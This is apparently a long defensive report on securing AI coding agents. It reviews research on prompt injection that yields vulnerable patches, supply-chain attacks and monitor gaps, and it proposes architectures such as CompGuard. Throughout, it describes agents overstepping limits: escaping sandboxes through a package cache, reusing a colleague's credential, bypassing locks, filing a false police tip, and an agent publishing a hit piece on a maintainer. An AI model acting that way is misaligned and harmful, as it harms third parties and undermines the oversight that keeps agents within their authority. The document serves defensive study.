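An "offline" agent may still be connected to an internal package cache. According to Sucuri's *The Illusion of a Lock* (2026), OpenAI tested a research model in May 2026 in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The only outside connection was through a cache for package downloads, and the model's agents eventually escaped through it. A company that relies on such a cache therefore has to secure it as carefully as the sandbox.

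A compromised dependency can also change the code an agent writes. NVIDIA demonstrated a malicious package that redirected Codex, and Blockchain News reports that the resulting pull request looked harmless to reviewers. OpenAI declined to change Codex, replying that a compromised dependency already gives an attacker about as much power as redirecting the agent would. NVIDIA accepted this as fair. OpenAI's argument is convincing for the machine where the package runs, but a merged patch stays in the product after that machine, which may be a temporary sandbox, is gone.

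### Patches that pass their tests

A test checks that a program behaves as expected on inputs that somebody thought to include. Vulnerabilities usually involve other inputs. The agent's patch could put every midnight event on the right day and also let a specially made calendar file overwrite other files on the user's computer. Tests that use ordinary calendars would all pass.

The sandbox would not block this either, because the agent has to be able to edit the library. The harm comes weeks later, when a user opens the calendar file on a different machine.

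Peng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When “Correct” Is Not Safe*, measured how easily an attacker could get an agent to write a patch that works but contains a vulnerability. They took real GitHub issues and added a suggestion that read like ordinary developer advice, such as logging more information for debugging. They tested 12 combinations of three agents and four models. An attack counted as successful only if the patch fixed the bug, passed every test and contained the intended kind of vulnerability.

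Attempts to make the code expose private information had a success rate as high as 56.3%, for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. Attempts to make the code vulnerable to SQL injection succeeded at most 2.8% of the time in the main test. Peng and colleagues suggest that a request for more logging seems harmless because agents add logging so often.

Asking the agent to write secure code helped only a little. With Kimi K2, it reduced the success rate for exposing information from 54.2% to 43.3%. The team also replayed the actions from a clean run, so that the attack could affect only the final patch, and the attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time. A monitor that checked only the agent's commands would have missed these attacks.

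These models are now old, and the study used a language model to classify patches as vulnerable, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. Even without an attack, the study found vulnerabilities in 4.3% to 6.0% of the working patches from the simplest of the three agents, depending on the model.

### Newer measurements

More recent studies have mostly measured how often agents write vulnerable code without an attacker's involvement. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six frontier agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task removed the code where a vulnerability had been and required the agent to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

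The agents' code worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but it both worked and withstood the attack on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 did best. Every agent therefore wrote working but vulnerable code on at least 48% of the tasks.

In other benchmarks, too, agents usually failed to write code that was both correct and secure. In a test of C and C++ code that Rashidi cites, the best pairing of agent and model succeeded 23.8% of the time. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that the agent OpenCode, running GPT-5.4, passed the functional tests on 93% of its Python tasks but the security tests on only 28%.

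Every task in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* is set at a point in the code where the original programmers had made a security mistake, and the selection favoured difficult cases, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of agents' patches in general are vulnerable.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied ordinary work in 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Simple pattern searches found a possible security problem in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Developers later reversed 6.1% of Codex's merged changes, compared with 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's.

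The two results are compatible. A pattern search finds obvious mistakes, such as a password written into the code, but it can't find a missing check whose importance depends on what the program is for. Agents may make fewer of the obvious mistakes than people do. People may also have given the agents easier tasks, and the products have changed a great deal since July 2025.

Coding agents are more likely to write insecure code when similar code in the repository is insecure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same C or C++ task twice, changing only the similar code elsewhere in the repository. GPT-5.6 Sol's version withstood a known attack 91% of the time when that code was secure and 42% of the time when it was insecure. The average drop across five models was 35.4 percentage points.

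The experiment used only 20 pairs of tasks, but the effect was large and appeared in every model. Warning the agents not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but did not close it. If one bad patch gets into the calendar library, the agent may therefore imitate it in later code. For the same reason, fixing old flaws should make the agent's later work safer.

### Workflows that run before anyone reads the patch

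A harmful patch may do damage before anyone merges it. Many GitHub projects automatically build and test each pull request, which runs its code, sometimes on a machine that holds the project's credentials.

Pillar Security describes an attack on a popular repository where a misconfigured workflow let an attacker obtain a powerful token through a pull request. The attacker pushed changes directly to the main branch, deleted 97 releases and published a malicious editor extension. The attack took less than 45 minutes, so a maintainer who was briefly away could have missed it.

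GitHub lets a project require a maintainer's approval before workflows run on an outsider's pull request. This gives the maintainer time to review changes to dependencies and build scripts, which can run code before any test starts, but it works only if the maintainer reviews them. Keeping valuable credentials out of the workflow also means that approving a harmful pull request does less damage.

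Requiring approval for pull requests doesn't cover workflows that start in other ways. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used Claude Code to sort new issues, and anyone could trigger it by opening an issue. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes how text in an issue's title could make that agent install a package, the first step in an attack that reached Cline's production releases. The agent was allowed to run shell commands, a broad permission for sorting issues.

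### Who checks the code

A code scanner is the cheapest independent reviewer. It checks every patch for the same known dangerous patterns but, like Kraishan's searches, misses harmful code that doesn't match them. Another agent can consider what the code is for, so it should find more.

Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code that the agents had written. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, which suggests that a separate review step is worth having even when the same model does it. But they reviewed only vulnerable code, so the result doesn't show how often they would wrongly flag sound code.

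False alarms matter because most patches are sound. Suppose a company receives 200 patches from its agent, of which 10 are vulnerable. The reviewing agent catches 70% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The 5% vulnerability rate and 10% false-alarm rate are illustrative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable patches | 7 | 3 |
| Sound patches | 19 | 171 |

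A person would have to examine 26 patches to find seven vulnerable ones, and three others would go undetected. This is far less work than reading all 200, but after a run of false alarms, the person may start to dismiss real ones too.

An automated reviewer is more useful when its findings can be confirmed by a test. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security, for *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, that Mozilla's AI system for finding security bugs in Firefox filters out false positives very reliably when it has a clear test of success. Memory errors are easy to confirm because a standard tool detects them when they happen. There is no such test for whether a comment reveals a trade secret or whether a user should have access to a certain page.

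*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* applies this idea to patches. Before accepting a patch, its system, FALCON, attacks the changed code. If an attack works, the coding agent receives the evidence and tries again, for up to five rounds. Security improved in every reported configuration, and the code mostly still worked. But the attacker and the coding agent used the same model, so they may miss the same vulnerabilities.

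Agents are less dependable at repairing flaws than at finding them. *SecProbe* (2026) gave agents 353 tasks involving vulnerable repositories, and no combination of model and harness fully succeeded more than 30% of the time. Partial repairs were common, so a developer still needs to rerun the attack after an agent appears to have fixed a reported flaw.

### More changes than people can read

Suppose a careful review takes half an hour and a developer can spend two hours a day on reviews, which is enough for four patches. If the agent opens ten a day, either the backlog grows by six a day or the developer cuts each review to 12 minutes. Adding a second agent doubles the number of patches without giving the developer more time to review them.

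Agent-written code already strains human review. Sun and colleagues report that Google says agents write 75% of its new code. Kraishan found that Copilot pull requests with review records received an average of 3.6 human reviews each, and concludes that human attention is becoming the bottleneck. If the pull requests keep coming, reviewers may become habituated, like those Yu and colleagues studied.

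Better automated reports can save some of that attention. Willison (2026), in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, quotes Mozilla as saying that AI-written bug reports used to burden open-source maintainers, because a plausible but wrong report took almost no effort to produce and a lot to answer. The reports Mozilla received improved greatly within a few months, and it fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities with help from Claude Mythos Preview, though the fixes still took people's time.

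A company can limit how many pull requests the agent may have open, so that it waits when reviewers fall behind. This slows the agent, but a patch isn't finished until someone has reviewed it. Keeping each patch small also helps, since a reviewer can't properly check several thousand changed lines in half an hour.

The other option is to accept some patches on automated checks alone and reserve human review for the dangerous ones. Obvious candidates for review are changes to dependencies, build scripts, login code and code that handles data from outsiders. The selection should depend on which files changed and what they do, not on the agent's own rating of the risk. A typo fix in the documentation can probably be accepted without human review, but almost any fix to the calendar library's main code still needs it, because that code opens files from strangers.

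## Messages to people and actions beyond the task

A comment reaches people as soon as the agent posts it, without the review that a harmful patch can get while it waits in a pull request. Comments are also harder to undo than commits, which can be reverted to restore the old code, because deleting a comment doesn't make people forget what they read.

The people who receive these messages may never have agreed to deal with an agent. The calendar company chose to run one and can switch it off, but the stranger who reported the bug and the volunteers who maintain the time-zone package had no such choice.

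### Conversations with strangers

In most tests of prompt injection, researchers plant a text and observe what the agent does next. If the agent answers comments, an attacker can also spread the attack over several messages. The attacker could start with a genuine bug report, answer the agent's questions helpfully, and only later ask how the paid product handles the same case. By then the request would look like part of an ordinary conversation. Starting a new session for each reply wouldn't help much, because the agent has to reread the thread to answer sensibly.

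A single-message test can miss this kind of gradual change. Some behaviour doesn't appear after one request, so the tests in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) run for up to three exchanges.

Replies can also leak data, as the public comment in GitLost did. Public replies also give a stranger some of the feedback that the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* had, because the stranger can see which wording got an answer and try again.

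### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent had proposed a small speed improvement in response to an issue marked as suitable for newcomers. According to PC Gamer, the issue was open only to human contributors.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. According to *When Bots Byte Back*, it had looked up his coding history and personal information, and it accused him of discrimination, insecurity and gatekeeping. In a passage reproduced on jmason.ie (2026), Shambaugh says that closing the request was routine and calls the post an "angry hit piece". He worried about what would happen when somebody searched for his name. He thought a person would probably be confused but could work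 out what had happened from GitHub, whereas he was less sure that another agent could.

Soon afterwards, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed sentences to Shambaugh that he had never written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the writers asked a chatbot for quotations and that it made some up because his blog blocks AI agents. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

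The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to a copy on Longterm Wiki of a later post by Shambaugh, the operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after its post appeared.

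The operator is anonymous, so it is hard to check how much of the attack the agent came up with on its own. But no outsider is known to have planted an instruction, and the sandbox seems to have worked, although it protected only the operator and not Shambaugh.

The Rule of Two might also have allowed this agent. It read strangers' text and published its own, but according to its operator, it had no private data to leak. In defending the rule, Ayzenberg overlooks other people's reputations, which an agent can damage using only a public account.

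An egress allowlist might not have helped either. The blog was on GitHub Pages, which publishes websites from GitHub repositories, so an agent allowed to contact GitHub could have had all the access it needed.

### Actions that nobody requested

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents misbehaved. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, or doing more than the user authorised.

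In one example adapted from the log, an agent prepared to post a script on GitHub's public snippet service to get help with debugging, although the user might have considered the script confidential. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. These actions are hard to recognise as dangerous partly because a programmer in a hurry might do either.

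Anthropic distinguishes overeagerness from an honest mistake, such as believing that a shared branch belongs to the agent alone. Better information might prevent the mistake, but it might not stop an overeager agent, which may already know that the branch is shared.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

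### Where the 17.1% figure comes from

Rashidi writes that agents take "benign but out-of-scope" actions at rates up to 17.1%, and that none of the access-control papers in the survey addresses the problem. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the source of that figure, uses "benign" to describe the user's request. The agent's actions could still be very harmful. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four agents shown in the example deleted the passwords.

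Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code with GLM-4.6, which is not an Anthropic model, on two versions of 76 scenarios. The versions differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to do. The agent overstepped in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) without that statement and in none with it.

So 17.1% is one result for one combination of harness and model, and it isn't the maximum. MiniMax-M2.7 reached 21.1% on the same scenarios without the statement. The main benchmark has 500 scenarios and covers more combinations:

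| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in the Claude Code harness as in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. OpenHands also completed more of its tasks, 74.8% compared with 69.9% for Claude Code. But the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out, and an agent working overnight may have nobody to ask.

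These rates probably overstate the problem somewhat. When a person rechecked a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of those flagged as overeager were false alarms, all in one type of scenario. The tests ran without a permission gate, so they don't measure how often an action would get past auto mode's classifier.

A developer probably can't solve the problem just by stating the task's limits. The benefit of doing so for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when Qu and colleagues varied other features of the scenarios at random. A clear statement of scope is still worth writing, since it takes only a minute.

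*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that adapts its scenarios to bring out overeager behaviour, found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks. In one data-migration task, all four agents shown leaked a live system's credentials without an attacker asking for them.

### Newer models

Lim and Neo tested more recent models using 100 real coding sessions from public GitHub repositories. They cut each session off partway, and another model continued it by simulating both the user and the computer. This made the tests more realistic. In 900 runs, no model stated outright that it was in a test, although five indicated that they might be.

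Overreach was low on average. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 (least concerning) to 10, and about seven in ten runs scored 1. But the unwanted behaviour appeared in anywhere from 1% to 94% of runs, depending on the model and the scenario.

In the scenario closest to the calendar job, the agent's task was to push its work and open a pull request. GitHub rejected the agent's credential, but a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The models used it in 1 to 6 runs out of 100, DeepSeek V4 Pro most often. A pull request opened this way would carry the colleague's name, so reviewers would hold the wrong person responsible. The scope of the agent's own token also wouldn't limit what the agent could do with the colleague's credential.

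In a different scenario, the agent needed to edit a file that the system had locked. All three models sometimes got around the lock. When the project's written instructions forbade this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 still sometimes did it. A company therefore can't assume that a written rule will be enough for the next model it installs.

### Unintended actions on real websites

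On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world effects.

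The best-known case is a false tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no such description.

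Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Such a list covers only the kinds of harm its writer foresees, and few people would think of false evidence in a murder case.

The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to the dates in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives might have spent those weeks looking for someone who didn't exist.

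In a separate case, Claude should have stopped before submitting forms to a government website but sent them anyway. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Claude sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", where Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given. The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely.

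### Tests with an accidental internet connection

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four more serious incidents, all during cybersecurity tests. Claude was instructed to break into a simulated target and told that it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained access to real organisations' systems. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed.

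Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. On closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary coding work, because that work doesn't involve instructions to attack something.

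Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but tests that need an internet connection can't be isolated. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5, and the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

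Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny reports that in October Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is sensible for a laboratory, which can test most things offline. The calendar company can't turn off access completely, because its agent has to publish a pull request.

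### Defences that also stop a mistaken agent

Blocking a dangerous action works whatever caused it, as Anthropic argues, but defences that look for attacks don't help when no attack caused the action.

| Defence | Effect when the agent is merely mistaken or overeager |
|---|---|
| Training against injection, probes and text filters | Little or none, because nobody planted anything |
| Approval classifier | Can block the action if it recognises that the user didn't authorise it |
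| Sandbox and egress allowlist | Block the same files and destinations as before |
| Narrow token | Sets the same limits, unless the agent finds another credential |
| Staged writes | Limit the type, number and destination of messages, but not whether they are true |
| Integrity labels | None if the agent misuses trusted information |
| Confidentiality labels | Still stop private data from reaching outsiders |

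The approval classifier is the least certain of these, since auto mode missed about one in six real overeager actions in Anthropic's test. Anthropic also found that auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three September incidents it had studied in depth. A different monitor, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. This supports hiding Claude's explanations from the classifier, as auto mode does.

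Hard blocks have to stop a persistent agent as well as an attacker. An agent that can't fetch a page may try a link-shortening service, and one whose token is rejected may look for another. The company therefore has to keep spare credentials off the machine and apply its network rules to a link's final destination, even if it trusts everyone who writes to the agent.

### Saying who wrote a message

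None of these defences labels the message as written by an agent. Willison had to use the style of the pull request and a row of crustacean emoji to infer that software was running the matplotlib account. The emoji are associated with OpenClaw, the agent software the account used. A clear label would let maintainers apply their own rules about agents without guessing. The Philadelphia police would also have known from a label that their supposed witness was an agent and had seen nothing.

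The harness should add the label, because a model that invents a sighting may also not disclose that it is a model. This is easy for a GitHub comment, where the software that publishes a staged write can attach a fixed sentence. It is harder for a web form with no suitable field, which is a good reason to keep agents from submitting such forms. A label also does not prevent abuse, since the agent attacked Shambaugh even though he knew it was an agent.

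Recipients also need a way to reach someone who can stop the agent and correct what it wrote. That person's name doesn't have to be public, since publishing it could expose a developer to harassment over words the developer never saw. A monitored company address would be enough if the company can trace each message to whoever started the job.

Rashidi describes a proposal to build such a trail into OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards for logging in and granting access. Agents would get their own credentials, linked to the person who authorised them. Tracing becomes harder when agents delegate to one another, because one agent that nobody can verify makes the record unreliable for every agent after it. Borrowing a colleague's credential would also leave a valid trail to the wrong person.

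A responsible person can't correct a message without knowing that the agent sent it. The company should therefore keep a copy of everything the agent publishes and have someone review it promptly. The White House has demanded that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised actions by their agents, according to Cross.

### Limiting whom the agent can contact

The simplest limit confines the agent to the thread where its job began, as GitHub's staged writes normally do. The calendar agent could answer the bug reporter but couldn't email the time-zone package's maintainers or start a blog. In the matplotlib case, this rule would have blocked the post about Shambaugh, but not an insulting comment on the pull request.

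A cap on volume would have reduced the 20 visa applications to one or two, though it would not have stopped the single police tip. A low cap also makes it practical for someone to read everything the agent sends.

For jobs that need wider contact, the company could require a person's approval before the agent writes to anyone new or publishes somewhere new. Anthropic's browser extension had a broader rule in August 2025, asking the user before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data, according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* (2025). Asking only about first contact would interrupt people less often, which should help them stay attentive.

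The approver would see the opening message but not the conversation that follows, so a polite opening could still lead to a quarrel or a leak. The rule might never apply in the calendar job, because the reporter made first contact by opening the issue. The agent could then reply without asking anyone, even if its answer described the paid product's code.

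## What a defensible architecture would need

The calendar agent could still describe the paid product's code in a friendly reply even if the company had adopted most of the defences described so far. Each defence limits only some kinds of harm, and an attacker needs just one kind that none of them covers. Several companies and research groups have therefore listed the limits that an agent needs in combination. Their lists largely agree, but nobody appears to have tested a full set of these limits on an agent like this one.

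### Limiting the harm after the agent is fooled

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) tells company security teams to plan for an agent that is mistaken or manipulated. It asks them to find the agent's "maximum completed effect", the worst thing it can finish doing before someone or something else has to make a decision.

The guide's coding example resembles the calendar job. A developer asks an agent to fix a parser bug in a private repository. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request. Text in the repository then tells it to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. OpenAI considers instructions to the model a weak defence here and relies on software outside it:

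- Dependency and repository policies block the unsafe changes.
- The agent's permissions let it propose a fix but not merge one.
- Network restrictions limit what the attempt can reach, and logs let the company work out what happened.

An agent fooled by planted instructions can still waste time on them or suggest a bad change, but these defences are meant to stop that change before it reaches production. OpenAI therefore distinguishes between what an agent attempts and the impact it actually has, and judges the defences by the impact.

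This example is easier than the calendar job in one respect, because its repository is private and a draft pull request shows the code only to people who can already read it. The calendar library is public, so opening a pull request publishes whatever is in it. Holding the merge for review would still limit the harm from a bad patch, but it would come too late to prevent a leak. OpenAI makes a similar point about an agent that reads customer records and drafts emails. Even if the agent needs approval to send an email, it has already read the records, and the data may leave by another route.

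For the same reason, the guide recommends testing tools in combination. A tool that reads private data and a tool that sends messages may each be acceptable until one agent has both. The guide also recommends never using a second model's check as the only protection against something that must not happen automatically, which implies that a company shouldn't rely on an approval classifier alone to keep code private. OpenAI reports no tests of these recommendations, so the guide is evidence of what one developer considers prudent but little evidence of how well the advice works.

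### Eight requirements

The requirements below come from OpenAI, Meta, GitHub and research on information-flow control. Each requirement has a published mechanism that meets it only partly.

| Requirement | Published mechanism | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content cannot authorise consequential actions | Integrity labels, as in CaMeL | A bug report has to influence the fix |
| No unsupervised session has all three Rule of Two properties | Separate sessions | Some information has to pass between them |
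| Secrets stay outside the agent | Credential proxies and vaults, as in GitHub Agentic Workflows and Terok | The agent can misuse a credential it can't read |
| Software checks outgoing data against its source | Confidentiality labels | The label covers everything the agent writes after reading private data, including harmless text |
| Writes are staged | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Fixed checks can't tell whether a patch is safe or a comment is wise |
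| New dependencies need separate approval | Pinned versions and a private registry | The approver may miss harmful code |
| Authority expires with the task | Revocable permissions, as in PORTICO | The model still has what it read |
| The company can trace and stop the agent's actions | Linked logs, with separate controls for stopping and revoking | Nobody can recall a public comment |

Keeping secrets outside the agent works better for passwords than for code. The calendar agent never needs to see its GitHub token, because other software can attach the token to its requests. But to work out why the paid product's tests fail, the agent has to read the product's code.

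OpenAI describes a way to give agents authority that expires. Starting a job creates a task token, which records who asked for the work, which running agent is doing it and what the job permits. The harness can exchange this token for short-lived credentials, each intended for one resource and action. If the job needs more access, the agent should pause while someone decides whether to grant it.

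Delegation complicates this, because an agent might gain power by asking a more privileged agent for help. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that authority should only ever shrink as one party delegates to the next. The last agent in a chain can do only what every member of the chain may do:

authority = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

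Here each C is one member's set of unexpired permissions. If a triage agent that may only comment on issues asks for help from a release agent that may also push code, the release agent may only comment while working on that request. Tallam's design also considers what has already happened in a session, so it can forbid an agent from sending a message outside after reading something confidential. Tallam built and tested the core that makes these decisions, but left testing with live agents for later work.

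Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps. If the company kills the calendar agent's process, a GitHub token that the agent has already passed to another service may keep working. Revoking the token leaves the process running with everything it has read. OpenAI tells companies to prepare for both, and to rehearse an attempted transfer of sensitive data before they give agents broad autonomy. It also recommends logs that connect the person who started the job with the agent, its action, the destination, any approval and the result. Because those logs can expose private data, OpenAI recommends recording only as much of the content as an investigation needs.

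### CompGuard

*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, November 2026) describes a research system that combines several of these requirements. It begins with tools that are harmless individually. One tool checks a project's settings and saves a report, and another posts saved reports to a team's chat service. The first can't use the network and the second can't open the settings file, but an agent that runs both can send out a password.

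Five scanners that examine tools individually flagged none of the 32 tools in the study, because nothing was wrong with any single tool. The danger came from the files, settings and conversation that the tools shared.

CompGuard, the defence that Shah and Kathrotia built, controls each tool call and what passes between calls:

1. Each tool declares in advance which files, network domains and environment settings it may use. CompGuard inspects the tool's code for hidden ways to run other programs, then seals the declaration so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
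2. When the agent calls a tool, CompGuard issues a lease, a short-lived permission for that tool alone. Only one lease can be active at a time, and the Linux kernel enforces its limits.
3. When the tool finishes, CompGuard revokes the lease and kills every process the tool started. The next tool can't inherit an open connection.
4. CompGuard records where data came from and marks passwords and keys as confidential. If a tool prints one, CompGuard removes it before the model reads the output.
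5. Before data leaves, CompGuard checks that the user asked for an external report, that the data neither contains nor derives from a secret, and that the tool declared the destination.

A developer must also approve changes to files that make code run automatically later, such as build workflows. The approval goes through a channel that the agent can't use.

The provenance record in step 4 tracks individual settings where possible. An earlier version marked a whole file as confidential if it contained even one password, so harmless values in the file, such as port numbers, were treated as confidential too. It raised false alarms on 10% of ordinary developer tasks, compared with 2% for the version that tracks individual settings.

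Shah and Kathrotia tested three Gemini models on attacks that chained harmless tools, completing 354 trials with each. They measured the effect on ordinary work only with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Measure | Without CompGuard | With CompGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Attack success rate, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.4% | 0.6% |
| Attack success rate, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.5% | 0.0% |
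| Ordinary developer tasks completed | 91% | 98% |

The more capable models carried out more of the attacks, probably because they were better at completing multi-step tasks. Three models from one family are too few to support the paper's claim that this is a general law. The rates without CompGuard may be high partly because many attacks arrived as routine work orders, so the agent was often following what looked like a colleague's request. In the 30 tasks that used advanced prompt injection, Gemini 3.5 Flash carried out 63.3% of the attacks without CompGuard and none with it.

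Surprisingly, agents completed more ordinary tasks under restrictions. Without CompGuard, nine of the 100 tasks ran out of time, and Shah and Kathrotia think firm refusals stopped the agent from doing pointless work. Davidovich and colleagues found the opposite when they restricted agents on Terminal-Bench, so the benefit may depend on the tasks. CompGuard also raised no false alarms in 615 calls to tools for diagnosing cloud services, but those agents had read-only permissions and little reason to send anything out.

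Some of CompGuard's limits come from its design. It notices certain violations only after they begin, and in one trial 18 bytes of a planted secret reached a local test server before CompGuard killed the process. An attacker might disguise the true destination of a connection to a permitted service that many customers share. The system runs on Linux, and other operating systems would need different enforcement. Shah and Kathrotia wrote the test attacks themselves and report no test against an attacker who had studied CompGuard and adapted to it.

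The calendar job shows another problem with the checks on outgoing data. The developer asked for a public pull request, and GitHub would be a declared destination, so the checks would block the pull request only if CompGuard classified its content as secret. CompGuard's published rules detect credentials, but an explanation of how the paid product schedules events contains none. The company could mark the whole private repository as confidential, but CompGuard hides confidential values from the model, so the agent couldn't read the code it needs to debug.

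OpenHands has adopted the one-lease-at-a-time mechanism, according to Shah and Kathrotia, so at least part of the design has moved beyond the laboratory.

### Separate labels for trust and secrecy

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026), published on 25 November, proposes a related system called ActiveSecHarness. It lets models suggest actions but uses fixed rules to decide whether each one is permitted. Like CompGuard, it tracks data through shared files, so one agent can't save a secret for another to send.

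The main difference is that ActiveSecHarness also tracks trust. It gives data one of four trust levels and separately labels it public or sensitive. An agent that has just read a stranger's issue may only read. Once the harness turns the issue into a structured summary, the trust level rises to "derived", and the agent may edit files and run tests without a network connection. It still can't run arbitrary commands or contact other computers. An agent that has read sensitive data can't do either, whatever the trust level. Cleaning up a text can raise its trust level, but only redaction or a person's approval can change a label from sensitive to public.

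Hegelich and colleagues compared this scheme with two simpler ones on 12 attacks and 12 ordinary workflows, each five steps long.

| Policy | Attacks blocked | Ordinary workflows stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each action separately | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| One warning label for anything untrusted or sensitive | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Separate labels for trust and secrecy | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

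The single label stopped every workflow that began with outside material such as an issue or a crash log, which would include most bug fixes. Separate labels let the agent work on a stranger's report while blocking the agent's network access. That is a good argument for the design, but it rests on only 12 workflows. Although none was wrongly stopped, the 95% confidence interval for the share of workflows wrongly stopped still reaches 26%.

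The test also used prepared tool calls instead of a live agent. These calls raised the trust level and released data at the right moments, and the script for at least one workflow included a person's approval. In a larger set of single-step tests, ActiveSecHarness blocked 124 of 132 attacks (93.9%). Hegelich and colleagues then added five rules for attacks it had missed, and it blocked all 132. The lower figure is a better estimate of performance against new attacks, because the added rules were written for attacks already in the test.

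CompGuard has the stronger evidence because real models chose the actions in its tests, but ActiveSecHarness comes closer to the right rule for the calendar job. The agent could fix the library from a summary of the issue, but downloading the time-zone package and opening the pull request both need the network. Someone would have to approve those steps, or the company would have to move them out of the agent's session.

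### Splitting the calendar job into sessions

Meta applies the Rule of Two to one session at a time, and a new session starts with an empty context. A company can therefore try to divide a job that needs all three properties into sessions that each have two. The calendar job might divide like this:

| Session | Properties | Work | What leaves the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | [A] and [C] | An agent reads the issue and the web, installs the package, and edits a copy of the public library | A patch, a draft reply, and the package's name and version |
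| Private tests | [A] and [B] | A test program runs the patch with the paid product, without a network | "Pass" or "fail" |
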